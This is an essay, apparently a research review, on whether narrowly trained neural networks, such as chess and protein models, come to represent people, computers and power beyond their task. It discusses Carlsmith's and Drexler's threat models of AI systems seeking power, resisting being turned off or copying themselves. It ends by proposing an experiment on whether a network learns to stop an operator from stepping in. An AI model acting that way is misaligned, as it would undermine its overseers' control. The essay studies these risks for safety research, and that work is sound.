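No published study appears to have found a narrowly trained network that represents anything beyond the causes of its training data. But those causes can include more than the task suggests. Networks trained on chess moves estimate the players' skill, and networks trained on protein sequences represent which parts of a folded protein touch. Whether a network would come to model people, computers or institutions depends on whether its data contains information about them that helps it predict. Board game data contains almost no such information, though trading or cyber defence data may contain a lot.

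Developers could train an AI system only on a narrow task, but they train the leading systems of 2026 on broad collections of text, images and code, which describe people and computers at length.

### Planning and strategic awareness

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) explains why narrowness might matter for safety. Power helps with almost any objective, so a capable system with the wrong objectives might try to gain power and keep it from people. Carlsmith argues that this danger comes mainly from systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or hacking, and have two further properties.

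One is agentic planning, which means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans toward objectives. The other is strategic awareness, which a planning system has if its model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real world. Such a system could predict, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would have to use those predictions in its plans. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) pairs this property with situational awareness, which means that a system has information that it is an AI and about whether it is in training or in use.

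Carlsmith argues that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plans but has no strategic awareness, because its models cover only the Go board. The same seems true of the chess and Sokoban networks that look ahead, since their known plans concern only the game. Planning can therefore develop in a narrow system without strategic awareness.

### The case for narrow systems

Carlsmith considers preventing planning and strategic awareness from developing. Many tasks, such as translating languages and classifying proteins, don't seem to require either, at least at current levels of performance. He also considers systems that have both properties but few skills. A system that was good at one kind of medical research but not at hacking or persuasion could be about as useful for curing cancer as a system with broader skills, and much less dangerous.

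He doubts that narrowness will be enough, mainly because planning and strategic awareness are useful, particularly for long projects such as running a company. For tasks with little training data, it may be most efficient to train a general system and then specialize it. Several narrow systems can also form a planner together, for example if one proposes business plans, another predicts their earnings and a third divides the chosen plan into tasks. And a system with a single dangerous skill, such as breaking into computers and copying itself, could still do great harm.

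Another of Carlsmith's reasons applies directly to the networks in the earlier sections. A sophisticated system might infer strategically important facts from data that seemed unrelated to them, in ways its designers might not foresee. He offers this as a possibility and gives no example. He also warns against assuming that an AI system will need the same abilities people use for a task, since such predictions have a poor record.

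In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) makes the fullest case for narrow systems. He proposes that many specialized systems could together provide every service people want from AI, including developing new services, without a single general agent. Each system would have a bounded task, limited resources and limited information.

He argues that a narrowly trained system will lack information that is absent from its inputs in both training and use. Inference can extend what the inputs contain, but only so far. For example, nobody could work out a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. He also argues that optimization removes whatever a task doesn't need. Off-task abilities use computation, and a well-optimized component would have none to spare for something like planning world domination.

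The optimization argument depends on how developers train the system. Drexler assumes that the training objective penalizes computation, and he suggests that developers could keep a system focused by making the penalty larger than the resources used would justify. Ordinary next-token training has no such penalty, so it may not remove unneeded information.

The argument also allows for modeling that helps with the task. Drexler expects a good translation system to draw on broad knowledge of the world, because knowing some chemistry helps in translating chemistry textbooks. He considers such a system safe because its task is bounded, but thinks similar knowledge could create enormous risks in an autonomous corporation that maximizes profit without limits. His case for safety therefore depends at least as much on the system's purpose as on what it models.

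### What a task seems to need and what lowers the loss

Training responds only to the loss, the measure of prediction error that it reduces, so a network can learn to represent information that seems unnecessary for its task but improves its predictions. For example, estimating the players' skill helps a network predict how a chess game will continue. An observer who thinks the network has learned more than its task needs may not have noticed how the extra information reduces the loss.

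A made-up example shows how much the size of the effect matters. Suppose certain positions have two plausible moves. Half the players are strong and choose the first move 90 percent of the time, while the others choose it 10 percent of the time. Suppose also that half the players use phones and half use computers, and that those on phones choose the first move slightly more often.

| Fact about the player | How often each group chooses the first move | Loss without the fact | Loss with the fact |
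|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 90% and 10% | 1 bit per move | 0.47 bits |
| Device | 51% and 49% | 1 bit per move | 0.9997 bits |
| Anything that never affects the moves | 50% and 50% | 1 bit per move | 1 bit |

Knowing the player's skill reduces prediction loss about 1,800 times as much as knowing the device does. The network also has to infer both from earlier moves. A few moves give a good idea of a player's skill, but identifying the device with confidence would take thousands, and a typical game has about 70. A network trained on single games could therefore gain almost nothing from inferring the device, even though the device does affect the moves.

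The same reasoning supports the argument that a network trained on a narrow task will come to model things outside it. Richer data reflect more causes, and longer sequences give the network more evidence about each one. Larger networks with more training can also learn effects too small for smaller or less trained networks to pick up. Training can favor representing these causes even if nobody has labeled them or knows about them. A developer who judges a dataset by its apparent subject could easily underestimate what a network will learn from it.

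### Protein sequences and the shapes of proteins

Protein language models are the best-studied test of this argument outside games. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string using 20 letters. The chain folds, so amino acids that are far apart in the string can end up touching. Models such as ESM-2 learn to predict hidden letters in these strings, and their training uses no information about the proteins' shapes.

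Evolution leaves traces of a protein's shape in its amino acid sequence. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one may do less damage if the other also changes to fit, so the two positions tend to vary together across related proteins. *BERTology Meets Biology* (2020) reports that attention in several protein models links amino acids that touch, and suggests that this helps the models predict hidden amino acids. If so, representing contacts lowers the loss, even though contacts seem remote from the task.

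In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) measured this without training a probe. They replaced each amino acid in a protein with every alternative and recorded how the predictions changed at all the other positions. They treated pairs of positions that strongly affected each other as predicted contacts. For a protein of length L, they checked the L/2 highest-scoring pairs among positions far apart in the string. The table gives averages over 1,431 proteins.

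| Method | Predicted contacts that were real |
|---|---|
| Linear statistical model of each protein's relatives | 67% |
| ESM-2, with no information about contacts | 80% |
| ESM-2, with a classifier trained on known contacts | 87% |

Information about contacts is also easy to find inside these models. Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, used ten proteins of known shape to select the attention heads that best matched the contacts, then averaged those heads on new proteins. This worked at least as well as the substitution method on all but the smallest of the models that read the string in both directions.

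The precision of both methods fell by 30 to 36 percentage points on proteins that the models were unlikely to have seen in training, though Thorstenson notes that these proteins may also have been harder. Both methods also failed on the two models tested that predict the next amino acid from the earlier ones. Most of the game networks learn by predicting the next token, so the protein results may not apply to them directly.

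Researchers have found that protein models learn other unlabeled causes besides contacts. *Protein language models trained on multiple sequence alignments learn phylogenetic relationships* (2022) reports that a model that reads sets of related proteins learns how they are related by descent.

### Did the protein models learn how proteins fold?

Biohub (2026), a nonprofit research organization, describes its model ESMC as part of "a world model of protein biology". It trained ESMC on about 2.8 billion sequences and says that the model has internalized the rules governing how proteins fold and function. In laboratory tests, 36 to 88 percent of the small proteins its researchers designed attached to their targets, depending on the target, as did 15 to 29 percent of the antibody-based designs. But the designs came from a second model that turns ESMC's representations into three-dimensional structures,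 so these results don't isolate what ESMC learned from sequences alone.

Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues found evidence that ESM-2 had not learned the physics of folding. They studied 18 protein variants that lack part of the usual chain and often can't fold properly. A structure predictor built on ESM-2 generally gave each variant the same shape as the matching part of the full protein. One variant of myoglobin lacks two helices. Its predicted shape left water-repelling amino acids exposed where the helices would have been, which makes that shape improbable.

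Other experiments suggest that ESM-2 stores which short fragments tend to touch. Researchers hid all of a protein except two fragments of 11 amino acids, then gradually revealed more. Revealing amino acids next to the fragments restored the predicted contacts about three times as effectively as revealing the same number at random. For fragments close together in the sequence, about 16 extra amino acids on each side were enough to recover half the contacts.

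Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, tested whether the models work out contacts only from how positions vary together. They swapped the 20 amino-acid letters for one another, applying the same swaps to every protein in a family. This preserves every statistical relationship between positions, so a standard statistical method fitted to the altered family found the same contacts. ESM-2 kept only 1.5 percent of its original predictions, and making the model larger did not help. ESM-2 kept 65.5 percent when they swapped letters only among chemically similar amino acids.

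They conclude that the models match patterns of particular letters. The test rules out a method that uses only the relationships between positions, but it doesn't rule out knowledge of chemistry. A chemist would also predict different contacts if a water-repelling amino acid were swapped for a charged one, because the molecule would be different. The failures on shortened proteins are better evidence that the models haven't learned the physics.

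The protein results therefore support part of the argument that narrow training leads a system to model the world outside its task. The models represent a physical fact that nobody labeled, but apparently only in the form that helps predict letters. A trading network might likewise represent that a large buyer is active without representing what a buyer is.

### What a chess record leaves out

Everything researchers have found represented in these networks, from game boards to protein contacts, helps produce or constrain the training data. None of these findings is an example of a network modeling something beyond its domain.

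A chess record contains almost no trace of computers, overseers or power. One possible exception is when a player secretly gets help from a chess program. The player's moves may suddenly improve, and a network could learn to expect more good moves after that. But advice from a strong friend could produce the same record, so the network would have no reason to represent more than a change in the quality of play.

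More training on the same records would not supply the missing information. The theorem that general agents contain world models does not show that a narrowly trained network would model the world outside its task, because the theorem covers only an environment in which the agent is competent at many goals. Even if a chess network did represent the use of chess programs, it would still need a forward model of the world outside the game to predict what would happen if it gained more computing power. It would also need a way to use that model in choosing its moves.

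### Tasks that involve people and institutions

Many tasks people might want to automate lie between a board game and the open world. The table gives examples of what could help a network predict the data in each.

| Task | What the data record | What could help predict it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Moves | The board and the players' skill |
| Delivery logistics | Orders, routes and delays | Weather, strikes, customs offices and dispatchers' habits |
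| Trading | Prices and orders | Central banks, other firms' strategies and the effects of the system's own trades |
| Cyber defence | Logins, network traffic and access rights | Attackers' aims, administrators' habits and who controls which computers |

In the last three, people and institutions cause much of what the network has to predict. Long records also let the network detect causes too faint to detect in a single chess game. A trading network that learned to anticipate a central bank would still be doing its task, and Drexler's optimization argument would give no reason to expect that knowledge to disappear.

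A system that acts can also influence the data it later learns from. For example, a large trading system's orders move the prices in its future training data. Records from a cyber-defence system might show when administrators restricted its access or shut it down, and what happened on the network afterwards. If those events affected the predictions or rewards used in training, it would be useful for the system to represent them. Because cyber-defence already involves control over computers, a system trained on it would have much less left to learn than a chess system before it became strategically aware.

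It matters whether such a system only predicts or also pursues an objective over time. A network that forecasts delivery delays could represent strikes and customs offices without making plans about them. Drexler expects broad knowledge to be valuable, and not threatening in itself, for tasks such as engineering urban transport. He is more worried about systems that act flexibly among people. His example is XiaoIce, a chatbot trained partly to keep conversations going as long as possible. That objective is easy to state, but meeting it depends on predicting and influencing people.

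These arguments are about what would be useful to represent, and the studies of games, mazes, routes and proteins did not test them. A network might also predict well in these tasks by using shortcuts that capture very little about the people involved.

### How much has been tested directly?

The most direct experiments concern whether developers can build strong narrow systems. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) trained networks on an artificial task in which some skills build on others. The networks sometimes had to train on a wide range of data to learn certain narrow skills, because the easier skills made the harder ones much faster to learn. Developers might therefore have to train a broad system and then cut it down to a narrow one. The study found that this is also difficult, because a skill often isn't confined to parts of the network that can be kept while the rest is removed.

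This makes it harder to keep unwanted knowledge out through narrow training, because a system cut down from a broad one may retain some of what the broad one learned. The researchers tested a training method that moves the wanted skills into separable parts while the network unlearns others. However, the need for broad data appeared in an artificial task, where "broad" means a wider range of related skills, so it doesn't follow that a protein model or a chess network would need data about people.

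No comparable experiment has tested whether narrow training leads to strategic awareness, and probes are poorly suited to finding it. A probe can learn only a property that varies between examples, but the network runs on a computer and people can switch it off in every example. Researchers would have to test for knowledge of these facts through the network's behavior, or create data in which the facts vary.

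Researchers could test this with a board game. Suppose an operator outside the game sometimes replaces a player's move, following a hidden rule that depends on the player's recent results. Researchers could train networks on long series of these games, vary how often the operator steps in, and probe the networks for whether the operator is about to step in. This would measure how strong an outside influence has to be before a network represents it. They could then train a network to win under the same conditions and check whether it changes its play to keep the operator from stepping in, even when that hurts its chances in the current game.
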